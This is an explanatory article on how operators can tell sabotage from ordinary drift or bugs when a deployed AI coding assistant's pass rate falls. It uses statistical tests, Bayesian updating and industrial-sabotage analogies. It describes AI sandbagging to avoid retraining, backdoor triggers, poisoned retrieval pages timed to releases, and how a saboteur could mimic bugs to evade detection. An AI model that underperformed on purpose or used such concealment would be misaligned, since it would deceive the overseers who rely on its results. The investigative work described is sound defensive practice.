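# Telling sabotage from ordinary drift when a deployed AI model gets worse

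## What can make a deployed model worse

An AI model can get worse after its release, sometimes within days, and the people who run it then have to work out why. Most drops in quality come from routine faults or a change in what users ask for. A few may be sabotage, meaning that a person or the model itself caused the drop on purpose. Finding the cause of a drop is called attribution, and it uses methods from statistics, computer security and ordinary debugging.

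Suppose a company's programmers use an AI coding assistant to write fixes, which automated tests then check. For months about 90% of the fixes pass, but over two weeks the pass rate falls to 80%. Four teams investigate, and each suggests a different cause. The security team thinks somebody planted bad material in the assistant's training data or the sources it consults. The AI safety team suspects that the model can still do the work but is deliberately underperforming. The product team says programmers have started giving it harder jobs, and the infrastructure team blames a recent update. Any of these could cause the ten-point drop, and more than one may be true.

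The apparent decline could also be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite ten repeated runs of one unchanged coding agent in which scores varied by as much as 6 points. In their own comparison of coding agents, a test on 45 tasks would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The decline may be chance if the company's figure is based on a few dozen fixes, but it needs another explanation if the figure is based on thousands.

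### The path of a request

When users say "the model" has gotten worse, they are almost always talking about a deployed system, which includes the model, its prompts, its tools, the documents it can search, and the software and machines that run it. Following one request through that system shows where a ten-point drop might come from.

The request first reaches the harness (some papers call it a scaffold), the software that wraps the model, sets its prompt and options, and manages its context and tools. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular harnesses, so a two-week window can include around thirty releases that might have caused a decline. Most of them probably have little effect on the score. Over 35 consecutive releases of one harness, a fixed model showed no significant gain, though it used nearly twice as many tokens, the word fragments in which models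 read and write.

Evidence is mixed on how much a harness can matter. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only what the harness did as the context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once, filled up. The altered harness shortened old tool results and intervened when the work stalled or became repetitive. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. However, the context window in that test was very small. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), by contrast, the harness explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded across 642 coding tasks, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task itself.

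Liu and Han's own experiment partly reconciles the two. They ran seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness led consistently. But the OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points on one model and led one of them by 14 on another. The deficit coincided with long answers that were cut off at a length limit and that OpenCode did not resume. So a harness update could plausibly cause the company's ten-point drop, but probably only if it interacted badly with that particular model. The same update might not harm a different model.

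The harness joins the programmer's request to a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes once and sends with every request. Changing even a line or two of these instructions can make the model's output worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces part of a decline in the company's coding tool to one added instruction about keeping answers short.

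The harness may also search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and paste what it finds into the prompt, along with notes from earlier sessions that serve as the system's memory. Both the store and the notes change through ordinary use. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that an updated document collection can alter a product's behaviour with no visible change to its code. The assistant repeats bad information from the store whether a manual goes out of date or someone secretly adds a page of bad advice.

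A router then decides which server, and sometimes which version of the model, will handle the request. Routing faults are awkward because they affect only some users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that misrouting at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to one model at the worst hour. The model behind a given name can also change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) records that the Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive models since May 2024.

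Serving software loads the model, uses it to compute a probability for every possible next token, and turns those probabilities into text. A wrong setting or a compiler bug can corrupt that last step without crashing anything. InfoQ describes an example of each, both from the same summer.

Hardware can also make a deployed model worse. A faulty chip can compute a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Results can also change when the hardware works correctly. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites more than 200,000 test runs in which the allocation of containers, the isolated environments where an agent's code runs, changed the pass rate even though the model and harness stayed the same.

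The last thing that can change is the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and make up the model itself. Weights do not degrade with use, so if the file is unchanged, any decline must come from somewhere else. But providers do replace weights, by training the model further or by storing them at lower precision to save money, and a customer who rents the model may never be told. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects users and that the provider does not disclose. None of the nine providers they examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer was the one described in the provider's safety documents.

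Such changes seem fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes from hourly checks on 189 commercial access points over more than four months. They remain suspected because two of the hosts declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. All but three involved models whose weights anyone can download, where a customer might have expected the most stability.

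Mistakes or planted material in training data affect users only after someone trains a model on it. If nobody has retrained the assistant since before the drop, its training data is unlikely to be the cause, unless the model has a backdoor, which is planted bad behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present. A backdoor can stay inactive in unchanged weights for months until the trigger starts appearing in requests.

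### Four families of cause

The four teams' stories correspond to four families of cause.

Data poisoning means planting harmful material in what a model learns from. The term also extends to material planted in what a system retrieves or remembers. An attacker might publish dozens of tutorials that recommend an unsafe function and wait for the provider to collect them for the next round of training. A page planted in the retrieval store can take effect the next time the system retrieves it.

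A model may deliberately perform worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. For example, it might read a note in its context saying that high scorers will be retrained, and then fail problems that it solves when the note is absent. "Deliberately" here means that the model has the ability and that its weak answers serve some goal it is pursuing, which need not imply anything about an inner life. There is some basis for this worry. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, mentions models that detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in tests than in use.

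Distribution shift is a change in the data a model meets, compared with the data its developers built or tested it on. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, give the usual formal version. Write x for an input and y for the right answer. The joint distribution of the two splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) × P(x)

A shift has occurred if the left-hand side differs between two points in time, and either factor on the right may be responsible.

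In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. In the coding case, suppose the assistant fixes 95% of small bugs and completes 70% of larger features. If four in five requests are for small bugs and the rest are for features, its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70, or 90%. Then the programmers come to trust it, and features rise to three in five requests, which lowers the overall rate to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70, or 80%. The change in requests accounts for the whole drop, because the assistant is exactly as good as before at both kinds of work.

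Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so that the same input now has a different right answer. Say a software library that the company relies on renames its functions. A request that had one correct solution in May has another in June, and the model goes on giving May's. If the new release spoils one in nine of the answers that used to pass, 90% becomes 80% again. (The notation comes from systems that pick a single label for each input. For a coding assistant, y stands a little untidily for whatever answers would pass.)

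Real cases often mix the two. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that data shifts constantly in practice and that these shifts often do little harm. Showing that the inputs changed therefore doesn't prove that the change caused the model's performance to drop.

The infrastructure team would suspect a bug, in a broad sense that covers coding errors, hardware faults, and unannounced product changes, including changes that worked as intended but did harm their makers missed or underestimated. For example, a harness release that lowers the cap on answer length, so that long fixes break off halfway, would count as a bug.

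### Two meanings of "drift"

In the statistical literature, "drift" refers to a change in the world, but the term is used loosely. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) notes that most dictionaries define drift as slow, whereas Bayram and colleagues list "sudden drift" as a standard type. They also found "concept shift" used both for a change in the right answers and for any abrupt change.

People who build on rented models often use "drift" differently, to mean that the system itself changed. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant that lists non-stop flights first for months, as instructed, then occasionally ignores the instruction after the provider quietly updates the model. The guide calls this "model drift". Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, use "behavioral drift" in much the same sense. In their trial, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed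 every test one day and failed one the next, which they read as a hint of a silent infrastructure change. They ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance would explain the result about as well. Their own list of possible causes for such a change includes new weights, new safety policies, a different serving system and randomness.

From here on, "drift" means only distribution shift, whether gradual or sudden. A change to the system itself is a bug or an unannounced change, even if it happens gradually. Using "drift" for both would not help someone trying to tell a change in the world from a change in the system.

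### Mechanism and intent

The mechanism of a performance drop is what changed and how that change lowered performance. It is separate from intent, which is whether anyone, including the model, meant performance to fall. Most mechanisms can occur with or without intent.

| Mechanism | No harm meant | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieval store returns bad advice | A manual went out of date | An outsider planted a page |
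| Training data teaches faulty code | A collection script swept up buggy projects | An attacker published them as bait |
| The harness cuts answers short | A release lowered a limit to save money | An insider lowered it to spoil a launch |
| Requests get harder | New customers brought new work | A rival flooded the service with hopeless tasks |
| The model answers below its ability | Training made it too brief | The model held back to avoid retraining |

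The four families do not divide neatly into deliberate and accidental causes. Poisoning and deliberate underperformance are intentional by definition, while distribution shift is defined only by its mechanism. Bayram and colleagues list "adversarial activities" among the sources of concept drift, alongside the seasons and worn equipment. When fraudsters change tactics to get past a filter, for example, the result is both a concept shift and an attack. Grouping these causes together is reasonable for their purposes, because detecting a rise in error rates doesn't require knowing the motive, but an investigator needs to know whether the change was deliberate.

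A deliberate change can also make a model worse without being intended to cause harm. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in its coding tool so that users would wait less. The company expected a slight loss of quality, and it reversed the change after users complained. Under the definition used here, this was a product decision that went badly, and it counts as a bug.

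In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) propose a list of causes for investigators to consider, mostly attacks such as poisoned data or a swapped model. They also insist on including a null hypothesis that nobody attacked the model and it did harm while working faithfully.

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much access the investigator has. With white-box access, an investigator has the weights and the training data, as the model's developer usually does. With grey-box access, an investigator has the deployment logs, prompts and settings but not the model's internals, as is normally the case for a business that builds on someone else's model. With black-box access, an investigator sees only inputs and outputs, which is often where an outside regulator starts. These levels are rough,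 since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the prompts.

If the company in the example rents its model, all four of its teams have grey-box access. The infrastructure team can check each harness release, and the product team can count how many requests were for features. The security team can search the retrieval store for planted pages but cannot inspect the training data. The safety team cannot examine the internals of the model it suspects.

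## What a drop in performance can and cannot prove about its cause

The company's pass rate fell from 90% to 80%, and each of the four teams can explain the drop. A pass rate measures how often fixes fail but gives very little information about why. Suppose many of the newly failing fixes end partway through. The cause could be a lowered length limit in the harness, a model that learned from poisoned examples to stop early, a model that stops early on purpose, or a run of requests for features too long for the original limit. The broken fixes might look the same in all four cases.

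Two causes are observationally equivalent when they predict the same observations. No analysis of those observations can tell the causes apart, so an investigator has to find other observations that can. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a fault in the model, a bad input, a poisoned retrieval store and a swapped model can look alike from outside. They add that randomness gives an attacker plausible deniability, because even a model that is working properly may give different answers to the same question.

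Engineers who run power grids and waterworks also have to tell sabotage from ordinary faults when pumps and sensors fail. A wrong diagnosis wastes time, since replacing a sensor doesn't stop an intruder who is falsifying its readings. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study software that controls small power sources such as rooftop solar panels. Three of their cases had different causes: an equipment fault, an attack that falsified data on the network, and an attack that corrupted the program's memory. In all three, the same six types of event occurred in the same order, from an abnormal reading to a bad command sent to the equipment.

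They separated the three cases by checking one quantity at several points along its path. In the fault case, the field instrument, the network packet and the application's log all held the same abnormal value. In the false-data case, the instrument recorded a magnitude of about 1.16 million while the packet and the log held 1.43 million, so something had altered the number in transit. In the memory case, all three records agreed and the number went wrong inside the program. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, with one detector at the controller and another at the plant. At least in simulation, faults and tampering affect the two detectors differently.

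The coding company could run a similar check on its broken fixes. If an answer is complete when it leaves the model server but short when it reaches the programmer, the harness cut it. If it was already short at the server, the harness may still have requested a short answer, but the team knows where to look next.

Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, give equivalence a mathematical form. They write η for whatever is pushing a machine off course. An attacker who controls the machine's actuators can push it only in certain directions, and a known type of fault pushes it only in certain others. Their measure compares two distances:

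M(η) = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A positive M points to a fault and a negative M to an attack. In the simulated machine, attacks push two variables in the ratio 3 to 2 and faults push them in the ratio 2 to 5, so the method classifies both test cases correctly. But if an attack can push the variables in the same direction as a fault, an attacker can match the fault's effect exactly. M is then zero, and better measurements will not distinguish the two.

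Nobody has a comparable list of directions for an AI system. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) points to another advantage that control engineers have, which is that faults in machinery follow the laws of physics, while an intelligent adversary chooses the attack. Software bugs are much less constrained than worn bearings, so an attack on software probably has more room to resemble an ordinary bug.

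### Changing one layer at a time

An investigator can also test a suspected cause by reversing it. If the infrastructure team restores the previous harness release, changes nothing else, and sees the pass rate return to 90%, then the new release was necessary for the drop. The investigator could not have learned this from watching the score alone, because the programmers may have started asking for harder work in the same week as the release.

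The same logic works on smaller parts. For agents that keep notes between sessions, *DriftGuard* (2026) describes removing one note, rerunning the whole task, and checking whether the behaviour changes. Checking K notes takes K reruns, which requires a lot of compute when K is large, but it measures what each note contributed. A filter for suspicious wording can't measure this, because a suspicious note may have had no effect.

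A negative test result can be as useful as a positive one. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm that runs the assistant tests an entry in its retrieval store and finds that the entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The model's provider, which has the training data, then links the behaviour to poisoned examples. An outside regulator who can see only inputs and outputs can show that the harm is systematic, but cannot tell whether it comes from the model or from what the model was given.

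Changing one layer at a time can mislead if causes combine. In Liu and Han's harness comparison, long answers broke off only when one particular harness was used with one particular model. Restoring either the old harness or the old model would repair a fault like that, so either change would look like the sole cause. But if a lower length limit and a poisoned page each spoil the same fixes, undoing only one leaves the pass rate at 80%, and neither looks like a cause until both are undone together.

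The table below lists what we would usually observe under each family of causes. Shift and poisoning are each split in two because their subtypes behave differently. "Rollback" here means restoring the earlier software without changing the weights or the retrieval store. "Replay" means running old recorded requests through the current system.

| Cause | Onset | Who is affected | Effect of rollback | Replay of old requests |
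|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug or unannounced change | Usually sudden, at a release or hardware change | Users of one version, server or setting | Repairs it if the fault is in the software | Scores fall if the replay passes through the faulty part |
| Covariate shift | Often gradual; sudden if new customers arrive | Users whose requests changed | None | Scores hold |
| Concept shift | When the outside world changes | Users who rely on whatever changed | None | Answers pass the old tests and fail updated ones |
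| Poisoned training data | When retrained weights go live, or a trigger first appears | Requests with the poisoned topic or trigger | None | Scores fall only if old requests contain the topic or trigger |
| Poisoned retrieval store | When the system first retrieves the page | Requests that retrieve it | None | Scores fall if the replay searches today's store |
| Deliberate underperformance | When the model meets a reason to hold back | Requests that contain the reason | None, unless the old software removes the reason | Hard to predict, because the model may recognise a test |

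Some causes are hard to tell apart. A backdoor whose trigger has only recently started appearing in requests looks a lot like covariate shift, because in both cases old requests still pass and new ones fail. To distinguish them, the team could reword the new requests, keeping the tasks equally hard, and check whether the failures depend on a particular phrase. This works only if the rewording happens to remove the trigger.

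### A worked example with probabilities

Control engineers have tried to combine clues like these using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and evidence with a probability attached to each link. *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, by Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, presents a way to get these probabilities from experts so that operators can tell intentional attacks from accidental failures. One such network deals with a floodgate in the Netherlands whose water-level sensor sends wrong readings. A technical failure becomes more likely if the sensor works after cleaning, while an attack becomes more likely if a second sensor is also wrong. Ten specialists supplied the probabilities because no usable records of real attacks were available, and nobody has been able to test the network on a working floodgate.

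AI systems have no agreed base rates either, so every number in the following example is invented for illustration. Before looking at any evidence, suppose an investigator gives a bug a probability of 0.70, distribution shift 0.25, poisoning 0.03 and deliberate underperformance 0.02. Bayes' rule updates each one:

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ P(evidence)

Here P(evidence) is the sum of P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) over all four causes. The first piece of evidence is that the drop began suddenly at a software release. The second is that rolling back the release did not help.

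| Cause | Prior | P(sudden onset at release, given cause) | Probability after onset | P(rollback fails, given cause) | Probability after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 70% | 0.60 | 95.3% | 0.05 | 52.4% |
| Distribution shift | 25% | 0.05 | 2.8% | 0.95 | 29.6% |
| Poisoning | 3% | 0.20 | 1.4% | 0.90 | 13.5% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 2% | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.90 | 4.5% |

The two kinds of sabotage start with a combined probability of 5%. The sudden onset lowers that to about 2%, because bugs often arrive with releases. The failed rollback then raises it to about 18%. That result is strong evidence against a bug, so it makes all three other causes more likely, but it doesn't point specifically to sabotage. A bug is still the most likely explanation, at slightly better than even odds.

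The 18% probability of sabotage depends heavily on the assumed 0.05 chance that a rollback fails to repair a bug. If the true chance is 0.2, the probability of sabotage falls to 7%. Rollbacks can fail for ordinary reasons, such as a corrupted cache that the old software still reads. A company with records of its past rollbacks could estimate how often they fail, and would probably learn more from that than from arguing about the priors.

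The calculation also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the cause is known, but they may not be. Poison that takes effect at a release probably came in with retrained weights, so the rollback would have removed it if it restored the old weights as well as the old software. Replacing the 0.9 for poisoning with 0.3 lowers the sabotage total to about 10%.

The causes must also exclude one another. Roy and Dey make the same assumption about faults and attacks. It is often convenient but sometimes false. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject poisoned examples during a genuine shift and so mislead a model that is adapting to it. An investigator could add combinations such as "shift and poisoning" to the list, but each needs its own prior and likelihoods. Any cause missing from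 the list gets a probability of zero, whatever the evidence.

### When a saboteur chooses the evidence

An attacker who knows the release schedule can plant a page in the retrieval store on release day and delete it when the team rolls back. Poisoning would then be as likely as a bug to cause a sudden drop in performance, and performance would be as likely to recover after the rollback. The likelihoods used so far are fixed, so they don't account for an attacker who chooses the timing.

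Evidence multiplies the odds of poisoning against a bug by the likelihood ratio, P(evidence | poisoning) ÷ P(evidence | bug). As poisoning imitates a bug more closely, this ratio approaches one. At exactly one, the odds remain 3 to 70 however often the same tests are repeated. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a limit of this kind for poisoned memory, and *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists how to tell legitimate adaptation from induced change as an open question for AI agents.

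Stuxnet, malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made its damage look like wear. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was more breakage than expected, but these machines often broke anyway, so mechanical failure and malware could each explain it. According to Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the centrifuges were an obsolete design that Iran never ran reliably, and a protection system isolated the failing ones so that the rest could keep working. Operators were used to seeing dead machines on their screens, which gave the attackers good cover. A coding assistant whose harness changes twice a day gives a saboteur similar cover, because its owners expect things to break.

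Imitating ordinary drift takes extra work, however, and can limit the damage, since a saboteur has to keep doing harm while hiding the signs of it. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into concealment, which required a working mock-up of the centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers also did less damage than they could have. Langner argues, in a passage that Quotables (2018) reproduces, that the malware could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

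For some systems the price can be calculated. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study linear machines with random noise. They describe how visible an attack is by a number ε, which limits how quickly even the best detector can become sure of it as data accumulates. If no detector can do better than guessing, they prove, the attack does no damage at all. For a machine with a single sensor reading, the most that an attacker can add to the controller's squared prediction error is δ − 1, where δ is the larger solution of

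δ = 1 + 2ε + ln δ

and the unit is the normal variance of the prediction error. At ε = 0.01 the limit is about 0.21, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 0.77. Perfect concealment means no harm, but a very slight risk of exposure already allows quite a lot.

A patient attacker can delay detection further by making the change smaller. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) analyses a standard alarm that adds up evidence of a change until the total crosses a threshold. If the average time between false alarms is γ, a change of fixed size sets off the alarm after roughly (log γ) ÷ D, where D measures how far the new data differ from the old. But an attacker who knows γ can shrink the change until the delay grows in proportion to γ, so the alarm takes about as long to catch the attack as it does to go off by mistake.

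In a related model, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) finds that the most damaging change has a size proportional to 1/√γ. If daily harm is proportional to the size of the change, the total harm before detection grows as γ × 1/√γ, or √γ. Making false alarms four times rarer would then let through about twice as much harm.

These results address the worry about imitation well if the saboteur wants nobody to notice the drop. Such an attack must look like normal operation, which does almost no harm, so the attack can do almost none either. The results are less reassuring in the coding company's case, where everybody has noticed the drop. There, the attack only has to look like a bug, so it can do as much harm as a bug, which can easily lower performance by ten points.

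The remaining difficulties for a saboteur who imitates an ordinary fault come mostly from the investigators' own interventions. A saboteur imitating a software bug has to respond to repairs as a real bug would. When the team rolls the software back, the saboteur must either stop, which ends the harm for a while, or carry on and no longer resemble a bug. Imitating distribution shift avoids that choice, since a rollback doesn't repair a shift. But under a real shift the model should still handle old requests correctly, so the saboteur has to let it do so when the team replays them. Each new kind of test adds a condition that the imitation has to meet, and meeting them all is harder for a saboteur who doesn't know which tests are coming.

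An intervention of this sort exposed an attack on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia in 2000. Pumps stopped responding, and the system raised false alarms and suppressed real ones. Staff first worked through the ordinary explanations, according to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*. Then one night, an engineer changing settings at the pumping stations saw them repeatedly changed back over about half an hour. An automatic process can also restore old settings, so this wasn't proof of an attack, but an intruder explained it much better than a broken pump did.

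The intruder was a disgruntled former engineer of the contractor that had installed the control system. Abrams and Weiss (2008) date his offences to between 9 February and 23 April, based on the criminal case. A case study by CyOTE (2025), a programme at Idaho National Laboratory, attributes many but not all of the early faults to insider intrusions. A sewage system with dozens of pumps presumably also had some real faults in those months.

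If an imitation passes every test the team can run, only records of who did what can move the estimate. Suppose an access log shows that a former employee's account wrote to the retrieval store on release day, and that such an entry is 20 times likelier under poisoning than under a bug. The odds go from 3 to 70 up to 60 to 70, or about 46% if those are the only two possibilities. (The 20 is as invented as the priors.)

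Records can also mislead if the attacker can change them. In the last of their five cases, Ahsan and colleagues start with a real equipment fault and have an attacker slightly alter one number in a network packet. The packet no longer matches the instrument's reading, so the analyst wrongly concludes that falsified data caused the failure. An attacker might do this to send the defenders after the wrong problem. A log is therefore much stronger evidence if nobody can alter it unnoticed.

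### Why intent needs separate evidence

Suppose the tests succeed and the team traces the drop to one batch of training examples in which unsafe code is labelled "correct". A tired contractor may have misread the instructions, or somebody may have wanted the assistant to write unsafe code. If the batch and the rest of the training run are the same in both cases, the resulting model is the same too, because the labeller's motive is not an input to training. Once the team has the batch, examining the model's weights therefore provides no further evidence about whether the mislabelling was malicious or accidental.

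The batch may hold some evidence, because malice and accident tend to produce different mistakes. Two hundred wrong labels scattered over ten thousand examples look like carelessness. If all two hundred fall on code that checks passwords, malice becomes more likely, though perhaps not by much, since a single misunderstood instruction could produce the same cluster. A saboteur who expects an investigation can also scatter the errors, though some would then be wasted on harmless code. The team also needs evidence about who submitted the batch, whether that person had a reason to handle it, what they wrote to colleagues, and whether they corrected the mistake when somebody pointed it out.

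An investigator can also find clear evidence of intent without knowing whether the attempt had any effect. Langner concedes that the problems at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had some other cause, partly because nobody outside knows how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected. He could still work out from the code what its makers were trying to do. An investigator at the coding company might likewise find a page obviously planted to spoil the assistant's work, remove it, and see the pass rate stay at 80%. The page would be good evidence of attempted sabotage, but the team would still have to find out what caused the drop.

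## Statistical tests for when, where and how performance fell

The coding company probably already records which fixes passed, on what day, and for what kind of request. Tests on these records can rule out luck as the cause of the drop in performance, date the change, and narrow down which requests it affected. They are much less able to show whether anyone caused it deliberately. Researchers have also designed tests for hostile changes, but these depend on assumptions about the attacker that may not hold in a real attack.

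### Whether the drop is real

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of results could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose 45 of 50 fixes passed before the drop and 40 of 50 passed after it. The easiest such test to understand, a permutation test, pools the 100 results, shuffles them, deals them into two piles of 50, records the gap between the pass rates, and repeats this many times. If the date made no difference, the real split is equivalent to one more random shuffle. Here, a gap of ten points or more in either direction turns up in about 26% of shuffles, so the drop could easily be luck. This fraction is called the p-value. With 450 of 500 against 400 of 500, it is less than one in 10,000.

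The shuffle treats every fix as independent evidence. If most of the new failures come from one project with a broken test suite, the company has far fewer than 500 independent results and should shuffle whole projects instead of single fixes.

Many teams can't quickly check whether a model's answers were right. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. These teams often compare the inputs from two periods instead. For a single number, such as the length of a request, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every possible length, the test compares the share of requests shorter than that length in each period, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares. Inputs with many numbers need many such tests, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests.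 With 32 tests and an overall limit of 5%, a team would report a change only if at least one p-value fell below about 0.16%.

Rabanser and colleagues compared several methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs, using handwritten digits and small photographs. They added noise to the images, rotated them or removed some or all of one class, and measured how often each method detected the change. The best method ran the images through the classifier already in use and compared its output probabilities before and after the change. It detected 47% of the simulated shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000. A popular alternative, which trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, detected 21% and 67%. From 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

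Those classifiers chose between ten labels, so their outputs were easy to compare. A coding assistant doesn't choose from a short list, so its owners would have to pick a numerical summary of each request. Any summary leaves something out, and inputs can change only in the part it omits. Rabanser and colleagues thought this very unlikely unless somebody was trying to cause it, and they did not offer their method as a defence against a determined attacker.

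A real shift may also be harmless, so a tiny p-value, though good evidence that two sets of data differ, doesn't show that the difference matters. Their check for harm uses the second classifier, the one that tells old inputs from new. It ranks the new inputs by how confidently it classifies them as new, people label those at the top, and the team measures the model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. In one test, objects photographed from new angles produced a clear shift but didn't reduce accuracy. They also found a shift in the standard digit collection itself, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set. The p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift made no practical difference.

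### Checking every day

A permutation test has its stated false-alarm rate if the team decides in advance to run it once, but people who monitor a live system check it every day. If the company runs a separate test on each day's fixes with a 5% false-alarm rate, and nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

Testing the growing total instead of each day's results slows the build-up of false alarms, because successive totals overlap, but every look still gives the average another chance to cross the alarm threshold by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. They used a standard lower bound on the rate of heads that should be wrong in 10% of runs. It was wrong that often when they checked once per run,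 but when they kept checking as more tosses came in, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. A team could divide its permitted error among the looks, giving half to the first, a quarter to the next and so on, but each look then has to be so strict that the estimate stops getting more precise.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that hold at every moment at once. Their rule is to raise the alarm at the first t for which

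L(t) > U + ε

Here U is an upper bound on the failure rate in trusted reference data, L(t) is a lower bound on the failure rate in the t results since monitoring began, and ε is the rise the team will tolerate. If U is wrong with probability at most 2.5%, and L(t) is *ever* wrong with probability at most 2.5%, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often or how long the team checks.

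One way to get such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is above some value m. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(x − m), where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and λ is the size of the stake. If the true rate is m or lower, no choice of stakes makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. So once the gambler has $40, the team can rule out m. L(t) is the lowest rate that it has not yet ruled out. (The betting version assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound when the rate itself may be moving.)

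The company's old failure rate is 10%. Adding a margin of 2.5 points, about what Podkopaev and Ramdas got from 1,000 reference examples in one simulation, would make U 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm sounds when L(t) passes 17.5%. A tolerance meant to ignore small declines also delays the alarm for large ones. If the true failure rate is 20% from the day monitoring begins, the gambler needs about 1,800 fixes to reach $40, even with well-chosen stakes, compared with about 165 if there is no tolerance.

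The tolerance lets harmless shifts pass, as intended. Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of digits and set the alarm for a 10% rise in errors. Only sliding the digits sideways set it off consistently, although this is arguably the mildest change to a human eye. The method needs the right answers for at least some cases, but they can arrive late. The coding company's automated tests provide them within minutes.

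### When the drop began

An average of all results since monitoring began is slow to reveal a recent decline, because the earlier good results offset the new failures. Suppose the company had already recorded 9,000 fixes with a 10% failure rate when the rate jumped to 20%. The overall average wouldn't pass 17.5% until another 27,000 fixes had come in, which would take nine months at 100 a day. Change-point detection methods reduce this delay by leaving out the good months, and they also estimate when the trouble started.

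The simplest is the cumulative sum. Let x be the number of failures among a day's 100 fixes. The company expects about 10 on a normal day and would expect about 20 after a drop like the one it suspects. It keeps a running score S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − 15)

Fifteen is halfway between 10 and 20. On a normal day the score loses about five points, so it stays near zero. After the drop, it gains about five points a day. In this invented example, the team raises the alarm when the score passes 12.

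| Day | Failures in 100 fixes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 |
| 7 | 21 | 6 |
| 8 | 18 | 9 |
| 9 | 22 | 16 (alarm) |

A good result on day 5 cancelled the bad one on day 4. The alarm comes on day 9, and the best guess for when the decline began is day 7, the first day after the score was last zero. If the harness changes about twice a day, this narrows the suspect releases from around thirty to perhaps four or five. The Page–Hinkley test, a standard detector described in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, similarly adds up the differences between current and past accuracy and tracks the lowest total so far.

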